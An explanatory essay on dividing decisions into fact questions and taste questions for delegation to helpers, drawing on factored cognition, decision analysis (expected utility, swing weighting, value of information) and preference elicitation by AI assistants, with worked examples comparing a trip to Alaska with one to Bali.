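# Decomposing questions whose answers depend on the asker's own preferences

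## Questions about the asker and questions about the world

A person who wonders "Where should I go on vacation?" can split the question into smaller ones. Is the passport valid? How warm is Bali in February? Does this person prefer warmth to wilderness? Which drawbacks of each place are worth mentioning? The person could give some of these to a travel agent, a friend or an AI system, then combine the answers and choose. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, took up this idea as a possible way to get trustworthy answers to questions too big for any one person to work through. But when the right answer depends on what the person asking wants, it is unclear who else could supply it. Economists, decision analysts and designers of recommender systems have met the same difficulty in other forms.

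The *asker* is the person whose task it is and whose preferences determine what counts as a good answer (economists say "principal"). A *helper* is any person or AI system that takes on a sub-question. The vacation example goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes having two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge.

### Fact, taste and mixed questions

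A *fact question* is a sub-question whose right answer is the same whoever asks it. Bali reaches about 30 °C by day in February, whether or not the asker likes heat. "Is my passport valid?" is also a fact question, although it concerns the asker, because once a name replaces "my", anyone who checks the passport will find the same expiry date.

A question can be personal without being a matter of taste, and the two are easy to confuse. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of the subjective personal questions that people ask AI models, sorts chat messages with a prompt that puts preferences, values and taste in the same class as health, plans and practical constraints. That class is too broad for dividing up work, because a helper can settle a practical constraint with the right document, but there may be no document that records the asker's taste.

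A *taste question* is a sub-question whose right answer depends on what the asker wants. Two travellers with the same budget, passport and weather data can disagree about warmth and wilderness, and both be right. *Is That Clear?* (2026) constructed clean examples for an experiment on clarifying questions, using six scenarios with three small decisions in each. The scenarios combined hard constraints with a choice between options that did not affect the constraints, and neither option was "inherently correct". In the vacation case, the traveller chooses a climate within the constraint set by their passport.

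"This person prefers warmth" is in a sense a fact about a particular person, but it isn't made true in the same way as a fact like the date in a passport. The date exists before anyone asks about it and stays the same afterwards, whereas a preference may exist only in the asker's head, and sometimes doesn't exist until the question comes up.

A *mixed question* looks factual, but answering it requires knowing the asker's preferences. One example is "Which drawbacks of Bali are worth mentioning?" The list of true drawbacks has no natural end (the flight is long, February falls in the rainy season, the traffic is heavy, there are mosquitoes), so which ones to include depends on what this traveller minds. A helper who knows nothing about the traveller will choose by their own sense of what matters or by a guess about the average tourist. Every drawback they list may be true, but they may leave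 out one that matters to the traveller, who can't see the omission. That makes mixed questions riskier than plain taste questions, which are easy to recognise.

Labels with only two values hide questions that mix preference and fact. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives a yes-or-no rubric under which a query is subjective if it invites a value judgment "without criteria" and the output depends on preferences rather than evidence. "Which smartphone is the best right now?" counts as subjective, and a question about the battery capacity of the iPhone 13 does not. Adding criteria can turn the first question into one that any helper can look up, such as which phone under 500 dollars has the largest battery. The criteria still reflect the asker's taste, and somebody had to know that price and battery life were the right ones.

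*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead places questions on a range from "When was Netflix founded?" to "What should I name my child?" A question's place on that range depends partly on how finely someone has split it. Even the question about the child's name has factual parts, such as how common a name is and what it means in the grandparents' language.

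### Factored cognition

*Factored cognition* means solving a hard task by splitting it into small, mostly independent sub-questions that helpers answer separately. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, describes the aim as combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture.

In a thought experiment from Ought, a person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question from a field of physics they have never heard of. They would probably fail alone, but they can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. More generally, *amplification* means making a more capable system out of many copies of an agent that divide up a task. If every copy can also consult 100 more, 10,100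 helpers do about 2,500 hours of thinking, which is more than a year of full-time work, although nobody thinks for longer than fifteen minutes.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a version for language models. The model first writes a list of sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others. It answers the ones that don't depend on others, each in a separate context without the original question or the other sub-questions. The separation is meant to give the model less opportunity to slant an answer to suit the original question. The answers then go back to the model, which at the end answers the original question using all the sub-questions and their answers.

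The hope is that helpers who each see a small piece can together solve what none of them could solve alone, and that people can check each piece even when the whole is beyond them. In a later tutorial, Ought contrasts this with end-to-end training, where people supervise only the final result. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, illustrated piecewise checking in a 2019 talk by asking whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. One answer is that the approach had fundamental problems, and another is that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Someone who knows nothing about the project can't tell which answer is better, but can ask for the best argument on one side, then how strong that argument is, then whether a particular claim against it is true. The last step is a choice between two quotations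 from an encyclopaedia article, which anyone who can read can make.

The idea has a limiting case called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined in a 2016 post. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH, with reservations, as the most precise description then available of a person's considered judgment.

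### Why taste questions are harder to hand out

The researcher Beth Barnes used the vacation question to explain HCH in an interview with Filan (2021). Barnes's sub-questions included which climates the traveller likes, what flights cost and whether the passport is ready. Barnes then assigned one copy to look up flights, another to look up the climates of different places and a third to look up travel restrictions, but gave no copy the question about the traveller's preferences. The example was offhand, and the omission may do no harm within HCH, because every copy shares the traveller's tastes. With any other kind of helper, somebody would have to say which climates the traveller likes.

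More helpers can bring more evidence about facts. A hundred of them can read a hundred weather records and airline sites, and where two disagree, a third can check. However many helpers there are, only the traveller can provide evidence about whether they prefer warmth or wilderness. If they have never weighed beaches against glaciers, they have no preference to report yet.

Claims about the asker's preferences are also harder to check. Anyone can compare a temperature with a weather record, but only the asker can say whether "you would enjoy the warmth more" is right, and an asker who could say so confidently would often not have needed the helper.

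Isolating a helper keeps it from slanting an answer, but also from knowing whom the answer is for. AI systems that delegate already have a similar problem with facts. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a model that sends a helper model to the World Bank's website for figures on GDP growth. A rule against robots blocks the page, and unless the helper reports the failure, that information never reaches the first model. Preferences have to travel in the other direction, to the helper. If the traveller mentioned at the start that humid heat is unbearable, a helper comparing destinations can take this into account only if someone passes it on.

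An asker planning a vacation may be able to keep the taste questions and hand out the rest, but larger tasks don't divide so neatly. In an example from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the task is to choose between two designs for a public transit system, and the top-level sub-questions concern usefulness, total cost and possible risks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgments, for instance about which risks to accept, but their breakdown also has value judgments at lower levels. The total cost question includes the trade-off between immediate and distant costs, which is broken down into interest rates on debt, the returns on other uses of the money, and a taste question, "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences". On the usefulness side, a helper has to identify the most important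 considerations for each route or group of users, which is a mixed question.

The asker can't be available to every helper in a tree like that. If strangers replaced the 10,100 copies in Ought's thought experiment and each asked one question about the asker's preferences, the asker would need 28 hours to answer them all at ten seconds each.

Preferences also affect more than one branch of a question. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) recommends that people who build AI systems consider how strongly the parts of a task depend on one another before delegating any of it. Preferences create such dependencies. A traveller who cares most about wilderness needs different flights, different months and a different list of drawbacks, so a mistake about that one preference spoils the work of several helpers who each did their own piece correctly.

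A mixed question can sometimes be replaced with a similar factual one. Stuhlmüller's main example was "Should I get laser eye surgery?", where a good answer has to consider both medical facts and the patient's preferences. Which factors matter is a mixed question, but a stranger can report which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, and another stranger can largely check that report. This replaces the patient's sense of what matters with the posters'. It also doesn't settle the decision, because whether the risk of complications outweighs ten years without glasses depends on how much this patient cares about each. Stuhlmüller named more subjective questions as a direction for later experiments. In the talk, he also assumed that the experts don't care about the asker and want only a high score for their answers, so they would have no reason of their own to find out what the patient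 cares about.

### Who could answer a taste question

If nobody is given the job, some helper will end up guessing. The possible answerers would each have to know something different.

- The asker would have to know their own preference, or be able to form one when the question comes, and understand the options well enough to apply it.
- Records of the asker's behaviour, such as past bookings, can stand in for the asker's word. Whoever reads them would have to know which choices came from what the asker wanted and which from price, habit or a lack of alternatives.
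- People and AI models that know the asker would have to know where this person differs from most people, and from themselves.
- Copies of the asker start with the right preferences. They would have to know enough about the larger task to apply those preferences to a small piece of it.
- Helpers with preferences of their own would have to know what the asker wants and also have some reason to act on it, and the asker would have to know where the two sets of preferences part.

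## Separating tastes from facts in a decision

An asker who wants to delegate the factual parts of a decision must first separate them from the rest. The standard method in decision analysis is to take probabilities from experts and preferences from the person deciding, then combine them arithmetically. Ronald Howard, who named the field in the 1960s, applied this method to risks of death in a 1980 essay. Experts assess how large a risk is, and the person who would bear it supplies the preferences. Howard added that only that person, or an agent they have chosen, may ethically use the method.

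*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints the essay alongside a case by P. A. Owen and S. B. Engle about a fictional company with asbestos insulation in its plant. The company can leave the insulation alone, repair it for $500,000 or replace it for $5 million. An industrial hygienist puts the chance of significant exposure within five years at about 10 per cent if the company does nothing and 5 per cent if it makes repairs. Medical staff estimate how many cancers a given dose would cause. None of these experts has to judge how much a worker's safety is worth. An analyst combines their estimates and finds that the choice depends on how much the company would spend to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a worker's death. At $5 or more, replacement is justified, and below $1 the company should leave the insulation alone. The managers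 supply that number, although by Howard's rule it should have come from the workers.

### Expected utility

The formula that combines the two kinds of input is *expected utility*, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x)

Here p(x | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *x*, and the utility u(x) measures how much the decision maker likes that outcome. The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and the best action is the one with the highest total.

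*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) uses the example of skating on a frozen lake. Suppose the ice has a 0.8 probability of holding and a 0.2 probability of breaking. If skating is worth 1, getting wet is worth −1 and staying on the bank is worth 0, then trying the ice has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and it makes sense to skate. Someone who minds getting wet five times as much can use the same report about the ice, but their expected utility is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so it makes sense for them to stay on the bank.

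If someone won't walk across a frozen river, an onlooker can't tell from that alone whether the person thinks the ice is thin or hates cold water. *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, a review of the field, credits Frank Ramsey with recognising that probability and utility are closely intertwined, and with showing that an observer can infer both from a person's choices among gambles. Decision analysts usually ask about the two separately, so that each question can go to whoever can best answer it.

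### Adding up the attributes

A vacation has several attributes that matter at once, and the traveller has to trade them off. The usual tool, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, is an *additive value function*:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each *s* is a score for one attribute, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Each *w* is a *weight*, which is how much that attribute matters relative to the others, and the weights add up to 1. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a study for the US Air Force that compared 43 system concepts on 134 attributes this way. The function applies to options whose outcomes are known; when outcomes are uncertain, the analyst still needs probabilities and utilities.

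Suppose two travellers, a sunbather and a hiker, agree on every score for Alaska and Bali but have different weights.

| Attribute | Alaska's score | Bali's score | Sunbather's weight | Hiker's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Wilderness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ease | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For the sunbather, Alaska comes to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.53, and Bali to 0.63. For the hiker, Alaska comes to 0.73 and Bali to 0.47. The two travellers get different answers from the same facts, so further research on either place would not make them agree.

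A helper only needs to know how much weight the traveller puts on warmth to give the right advice here. Bali leads by 0.7 on warmth and trails by 0.5 each on wilderness and ease, so it doesn't matter how the traveller divides the remaining weight between those two. Bali wins whenever warmth has a weight above 5/12, or about 0.42.

The scores in the table depend on taste as well as fact. The 0.9 for warmth combines the fact that Bali reaches 30 °C with how much these travellers like that temperature. A traveller has to say how to convert temperatures into scores before a helper can fill in the row for warmth.

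Adding up scores is also valid only if the traveller's preferences have a certain structure. Smith and Dyer explain that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*. This means that, for any group of attributes, the traveller ranks the combinations within the group the same way whatever levels the other attributes are fixed at.

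Preferences that fail the test are easy to find. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the example of a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Red would have to score higher than white to match the first preference and lower to match the second, so no single pair of scores can represent both. A traveller who wants heat on a beach and cool air on a mountain trail has the same kind of preference.

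Bouyssou and Pirlot note that many authors blame such failures on badly chosen attributes. Someone who prefers pizza to steak but doesn't want pizza two days running also breaks the rule, and the remedy is to make variety an attribute. For the diner, the new attribute could be how well the wine suits the dish. That fixes the arithmetic but makes the work harder to divide. A helper who sees only the wine list can score a wine's colour, but not whether it suits a dish that another helper is choosing. Independence therefore also lets separate helpers score separate attributes without talking to one another.

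Even when independence holds, asking about one attribute at a time can produce the wrong scores. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a term for consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1. This person, if asked which quality is halfway between the ends in value, would naturally answer 0.6. But an additive function can represent these preferences only by using logarithms, which put the halfway point at about 0.45. An analyst who puts 0.6 into the sum may rank the options wrongly, even though the person answered sincerely.

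The correct question is how much of some other attribute the person would give up for each half of the improvement, which is much harder to answer. Smith and Dyer observe that analysts routinely ask the easy version, and so assume, without saying so, that people can compare the sizes of improvements directly. The economist Mark Machina questioned this assumption in 1981, writing that he would answer such a question "by asking what it meant".

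### Why a weight needs a range

The question "How important is warmth to you?" has no answer until a traveller knows which temperatures are on offer, even though it sounds like a simple question of taste. A sunbather might choose between Alaska and Bali mainly on warmth, but would choose between two islands at 28 °C and 30 °C for some other reason.

Ignoring this would distort the comparison between Alaska and Bali. Suppose an analyst stretches each scale so that the worse place gets 0 and the better gets 1. Bali now scores 1 for warmth and 0 for everything else, and Alaska scores the reverse. If the sunbather keeps the old weights, each place totals 0.5 and Bali's lead disappears, although neither the places nor the sunbather's tastes have changed.

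The weights have to change along with the scales. The old scores differed by 0.7 on warmth and by 0.5 on each of the other attributes, so the new weights must be proportional to 0.5 × 0.7, 0.3 × 0.5 and 0.2 × 0.5. That makes them about 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17, and Bali wins again, 0.58 to 0.42.

*Swing weighting* asks people to compare improvements across the actual range between the options. The analyst describes an imaginary trip with the worst of both places: Alaska's cold, Bali's shortage of wilderness and Bali's awkward journey. The sunbather can raise one of these to the better place's level and chooses warmth, which gets 100 points. The sunbather then rates the other two improvements relative to warmth, say at 43 points for wilderness and 29 for ease. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17.

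In a trade-off method, people state how much of one thing would compensate for a given loss of another, without using the word "importance". In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a consultant choosing an office says that having 78 rather than 70 per cent of clients nearby would make up for a commute five minutes longer. This exchange rate uses definite amounts, so another person can apply it without guessing what the consultant meant. The drawback is that the consultant has to answer many such questions, and another set of them when a new office comes on the market.

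In experiments, people adjust their weights to an attribute's range less than the theory requires. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this in the 1970s by having college students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found almost no adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range under two methods and found too little adjustment with both. On an index they devised, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, their results averaged 0.34.

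How the analyst asks the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat's (2009) review of this literature, *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, participants scored 0.12 on the index when they rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. The trade-off method had its own bias, giving more weight to the most important attribute than the other two did.

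People who rate an attribute's importance may be expressing a general attitude towards it rather than a particular trade-off. Stewart and Ely suggested this after finding in 1984 that the weights were only weakly sensitive to the attribute's range. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity in five of six experiments. The exception used made-up scales that participants couldn't connect with anything they knew, which suggests that people normally rely on a range they know from experience. But Goldstein found in 1990 that graduate students did adjust their weights when the range of apartment rents changed.

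Adjusting the weights too little often leaves the final choice unchanged, but Monat constructed a case where it doesn't. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the worst car on each attribute scores 0 and the best scores 10, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 points to 3.0, although it saves the buyer only $200 and is worst or tied for worst on everything else. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. Monat also gives the weights for an index of 0.62, which Fischer's participants reached with swing weighting. The cheapest car still wins with those weights, by about 5.1 to 4.9.

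Monat's remedy is to let people keep their importance weights and set the ends of each scale from their own experience, for example from a terrible price to an excellent one. This seems to match how people think, but the asker still has to supply the ends. Either way, an asker who tells a helper only that warmth matters a lot has left out the range, so the helper will guess it.

### Can a helper report facts without values?

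The division of labour depends on experts being able to report facts without adding value judgments of their own. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they can't. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner pointed out that statisticians make the same kind of choice when they pick a significance level, which is a choice about how much risk of error to accept.

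A travel agent who says the tap water somewhere is safe has judged that the chance of illness is low enough. A chance of 1 in 200 might be low enough for a healthy adult but far too high for someone with a weak immune system.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict would be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would still be wrong for the veterinarian. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to report one probability, which the physician and the veterinarian each combine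 with their own utilities. The scientist could instead make a separate decision for each of them, but would then need to know what each has at stake. Someone asking a mixed question has the same two options. They can get a probability from the helper, or they can tell the helper their relevant preferences.

Rudner anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that stating that the probability is *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which requires a value judgment, as accepting any hypothesis does. Jeffrey answered that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. That seems right, since a person can bet at four to one without first accepting a theory about their own degree of belief. But Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious and listed further difficulties. The proposal presupposes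 a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, would be hard to put into practice, and doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. Jeffrey allowed that these difficulties might be fatal.

Later philosophers have mostly attacked the idea that reporting a probability is neutral. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they must report their results. Suppose an adviser has to choose between "likely" and "very likely" on borderline evidence. One choice risks alarm and the other complacency, so the adviser has to judge which is worse. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how philosophers tried to confine values to the discovery stage,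 and writes that they could not keep values completely out of the justification of theories.

The asbestos case supports these critics, although Owen and Engle offer it as a success for decision analysis. They report a "conservative bias" among health specialists, which they trace to a concern for preserving life. If a specialist estimates the danger on the high side out of caution, and managers then pay extra for safety, the decision counts caution twice, though nobody chose to do so. The analyst also began by counting only lung cancer. Someone had to judge that the other possible health effects could wait, because even an honest estimate of the probability of lung cancer does not cover them.

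Jeffrey's reply therefore works best when the asker has already specified the outcome and the helper can give a number for it. It helps less with deciding which outcomes to assess, how long to keep looking for evidence, and how to word the result.

### The pointers problem

In the expected utility formula, the outcome *x* appears twice, once with a probability and once with a utility. The helper who supplies the probability and the asker who supplies the utility must mean the same thing by *x*. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that they may not, and considers this the main conceptual barrier to AI alignment.

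Wentworth starts from an idealised person who maximises expected utility using a mental model of the world. Most things in the model, such as trees and other people's happiness, are *latent variables*, which the person infers rather than observes directly. The person's values depend on the true state of these variables, not on the person's estimate of it. For example, someone who cares about a friend who went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing it.

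Suppose an AI system tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. They rank worlds low when the pictures show mass graves. Even though the person answered sincerely, the system may conclude that they object to genocide only when they see evidence of it.

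Asking the person to rank descriptions of the system's possible actions doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to predict what each action leads to. They may lack the concepts to do that, as a premodern thinker would if the action involved genetic engineering.

Some of the things people value may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an accurate model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to "ghosts". A helper who adopts the person's model will make bad predictions, but one who keeps a better model may be unable to represent the person's values in it. Wentworth calls matching those values to the better model the "pointers problem", because the variables in a person's model seem to point to things in the world, but it isn't clear what, if anything, each of them points to.

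The problem is more serious for some concepts than for others. Wentworth thinks that even an alien could work out what people mean by "tree", because trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and learning about one tree helps to predict others. It is harder to work out what a traveller means by an "unspoiled" beach. A helper can find figures for hotels, visitors and plastic waste, but can't give a probability that a beach is unspoiled until someone says how these figures bear on it. A human travel agent may guess well because they grew up with similar ideas about beaches. A helper with a much more accurate model of coastlines could do worse if that model divides up the world differently.

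### Which questions stay mixed

Many questions that mix facts with preferences are fairly easy to separate into the two. A helper can tell a traveller the chance of illness from drinking the water rather than call it safe, and the number of hours a flight takes rather than call it too long. The traveller can then decide how much risk and flying time to accept.

The question "Which drawbacks of Bali are worth mentioning?" can be only partly separated into tastes and facts. Suppose the sunbather has given a helper the weights, the scores and the rules for turning facts into scores. Bali leads Alaska by 0.63 to 0.53, so a drawback could change the choice only if it takes at least 0.10 off Bali's total. An extra stopover that lowers the ease score from 0.3 to 0.1 takes off 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the helper can leave it out. Humidity that lowers the warmth score from 0.9 to 0.6 takes off 0.5 × 0.3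 = 0.15, which would make Alaska the better choice, so the helper should mention it. But mosquitoes don't belong to any of the three attributes, and a helper who follows the table will leave them out however much the sunbather hates them, so someone who knows the sunbather still has to decide what goes into the table.

Whether a helper has checked enough also depends on both facts and preferences, though the asker can often settle it by saying how bad a mistake would be. A number from the traveller or the helper isn't enough to settle what a word like "unspoiled" means. The traveller has to look at particular beaches and judge which ones count, and may only form the preference while doing so.

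## Choosing which questions to put to the asker

A helper can ask for the traveller's weights, but every question takes the traveller's time, and most wouldn't change where the traveller goes. *Preference elicitation* means finding out what someone wants by asking questions or offering choices. To do it well, a helper has to track what is still uncertain, estimate what each possible question would add, and stop when the next one isn't worth the time it takes.

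### Learning weights from replies

Elicitation usually starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each set of weights the asker might have. Suppose a helper knows the scores for Alaska and Bali and thinks the traveller is equally likely to have the sunbather's weights or the hiker's.

People find it hard to state a weight as a number. Many methods therefore have them choose between two options. The helper could offer a choice between two imaginary trips that are equally easy to arrange. The hot trip has the best score for warmth and the worst for wilderness, and the wild trip has the reverse.

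People choose inconsistently and sometimes misread questions, so the helper also needs a *likelihood*, which is the probability of each reply given each set of weights. For choices between two options, the usual likelihood is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V(A) − V(B))))

V is the value of an option under the asker's weights, and *k* is how consistently the asker chooses. The probability of choosing A is one half when the options are worth the same, and it approaches 1 as A's value rises above the other's. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that developers commonly use the same model to train AI systems on human preferences.

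The hot trip is worth 0.2 more than the wild one to the sunbather (0.5 against 0.3) and 0.3 less to the hiker (0.2 against 0.5). If *k* is 10, the sunbather picks the hot trip with probability 0.88 and the hiker with probability 0.05.

After the reply, the helper updates the prior using Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each type of traveller by the probability that this type would give that reply, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. If the traveller picks the hot trip, the probability that they are a sunbather rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If they pick the wild one, it falls to 0.11.

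### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is how much the expected value of a decision rises if the decision maker gets an answer before choosing:

VoI(q) = Σ p(r) · max EU(a | r) − max EU(a)

The sum runs over the possible replies *r* to question *q*, and each "max" takes the best action *a* given what the decision maker knows at that point. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues credit the idea to 1960s work by Howard and by Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

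If the helper has to choose at once, Alaska has an expected value of (0.53 + 0.73) / 2 = 0.63 and Bali has 0.55, so the helper picks Alaska. If a perfect taste question first reveals which weights the traveller has, a sunbather goes to Bali, worth 0.63, and a hiker goes to Alaska, worth 0.73. The average is 0.68, so the question is worth 0.05. All of that gain comes from the sunbather, who would otherwise have gone to Alaska.

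The choice between the hot trip and the wild trip is worth less, about 0.038, because the reply is sometimes misleading. A more realistic version, in which the imaginary trips have the actual warmth and wilderness scores of Bali and Alaska, is worth only 0.012. The sunbather answers as reliably as before, but the hiker sees less difference between the trips and picks the warm one a quarter of the time.

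The same calculation shows when to stop asking questions. If the burden of answering each question is equivalent to a loss of 0.02 for the traveller, it is worth asking them to choose between the hot trip and the wild trip. After either reply, even a perfect second question would add at most 0.013, so the helper should book the trip.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an AI assistant that follows this rule. A language model proposes several guesses about what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. For each guess, the assistant simulates the user's reply to a possible question and estimates how much that reply would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In a test of household task planning, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences. A model trained specifically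 to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

Under the rule, whether to ask also depends on how easily the user can fix a mistake. In a second test, simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, and the assistant often found that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting to be corrected. Similarly, a travel agent can suggest a hotel without asking much, because the traveller can say no, but should ask more before buying a non-refundable ticket.

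### Taste and fact questions that pay only together

Suppose the traveller lives in the United States and so needs a passport for Bali but not for Alaska. There is a 50% chance that the passport has expired and can't be renewed in time, and a failed trip to Bali is worth 0.

| What the helper finds out first | Best choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Alaska | 0.63 |
| The traveller's weights | Alaska, whatever the reply | 0.63 |
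| Whether the passport is valid | Alaska, whatever the reply | 0.63 |
| Both | Bali for a sunbather with a valid passport, otherwise Alaska | 0.655 |

Asking only about taste is now worth nothing. A sunbather would value a successful trip to Bali at 0.63, but an even chance of failure reduces that to 0.315, below the 0.53 they would get from Alaska. Asking only about the passport is also worth nothing, because a traveller with a valid passport and unknown tastes should still go to Alaska. Asking both questions is worth 0.025, because a quarter of travellers turn out to be sunbathers who can go to Bali, and each of them gains 0.10.

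If one helper estimates the value of the taste question and another estimates the value of the passport question, each will correctly report that its question is worthless on its own, and nobody will ask either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant could make the same mistake, because it values each question as if it had to act straight after the reply. A common alternative is to pick the question with the highest *information gain*, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty. This can lead to the opposite mistake of overvaluing a question. The taste question would remove all uncertainty about the traveller's weights, but it wouldn't change the booking without the passport answer.

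The value of each question depends on what the helper already believes about the answer to the other. The taste question has value by itself only when the chance of a valid passport is above 84 per cent, and the passport question only when the chance that the traveller is a sunbather is above 72 per cent. So taste and fact questions can't always be valued or assigned separately, even when it is obvious which is which. Somebody has to see both, at least to decide their order. If anyone can check the passport but only the traveller can answer the taste question, the passport should come first, because half the time the traveller then won't have to answer anything.

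### Choosing without a prior

A prior can be hard to justify for an asker nobody has met, and *minimax regret* doesn't need one. The *regret* of an option is how far it falls short of the best option under the asker's true weights. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed this rule into a method for eliciting preferences. Each reply rules out some weights, and the helper keeps asking until the largest possible regret of the option picked by the rule is small enough to accept.

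Suppose the helper knows only that the traveller's weight on warmth is between 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.5, Bali is better by 0.10, and at 0.2, Alaska is better by 0.26. Choosing Alaska risks a regret of 0.10 and choosing Bali risks 0.26, so under the rule the helper picks Alaska. The best next question is whether the weight is above 0.42, where the two places tie, because either answer reduces the largest possible regret to zero. Asking whether the weight is above 0.35, the middle of the range, would be worse. If the answer were yes, either place could still be better, and the helper would risk a regret of at least 0.08.

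Minimax regret ignores how likely each set of weights is. If 95 per cent of travellers were sunbathers, Bali would have an expected value of 0.62 and Alaska 0.54, but minimax regret would still pick Alaska to limit the occasional hiker's regret. The basic method also treats every reply as certain, so one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the asker's true weights.

### Where a prior can come from

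A language model can supply a prior when there are no data about the asker. In *Agentic-Priors*, *Agentic-Priors* (2026)

 being the paper that introduced the method, the model states a person's likely trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for an improvement, and a formula turns these into probabilities over weights. On seven datasets, this prior predicted choices better than an uninformed one. It was worth about as much as surveying 6 to 40 people, and most of that came from what the model knew about the type of decision rather than about the individual. The model also stated far too little uncertainty. A helper who relied on such a prior would tend to undervalue questions and stop asking too early.

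Another source is other people's preferences. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied preferences about how an AI system explains its answers. People who want detail often want worked examples too, so a reply about one preference helps predict the others. Their method learns these correlations from complete profiles, asks a new user five questions, and predicts the rest of the profile.

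The researchers scored answers on a scale from 0, for a generic answer, to 100, for an answer from a model that knew all the user's preferences. Their method, which used a statistical model with about 12,000 parameters, averaged 80.8. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained to ask questions by rewarding good final answers, averaged 68.5. On one set of mathematics problems, the language model had learned to ask every user the same questions.

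However, most of the method's score came from the prior. Assuming average preferences for every user and asking nothing scored about 75.5, so the five questions added only about 5 points. Choosing questions adaptively closed 24 per cent of the gap between that assumption and full knowledge of their preferences, while choosing them at random closed 21 per cent. The users were simulated and came from *PrefDisco*, a benchmark by Li, Bose and colleagues (2025). Language models wrote the personas and their preferences, so the correlations may partly reflect what language models assume about people.

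### Language models as questioners

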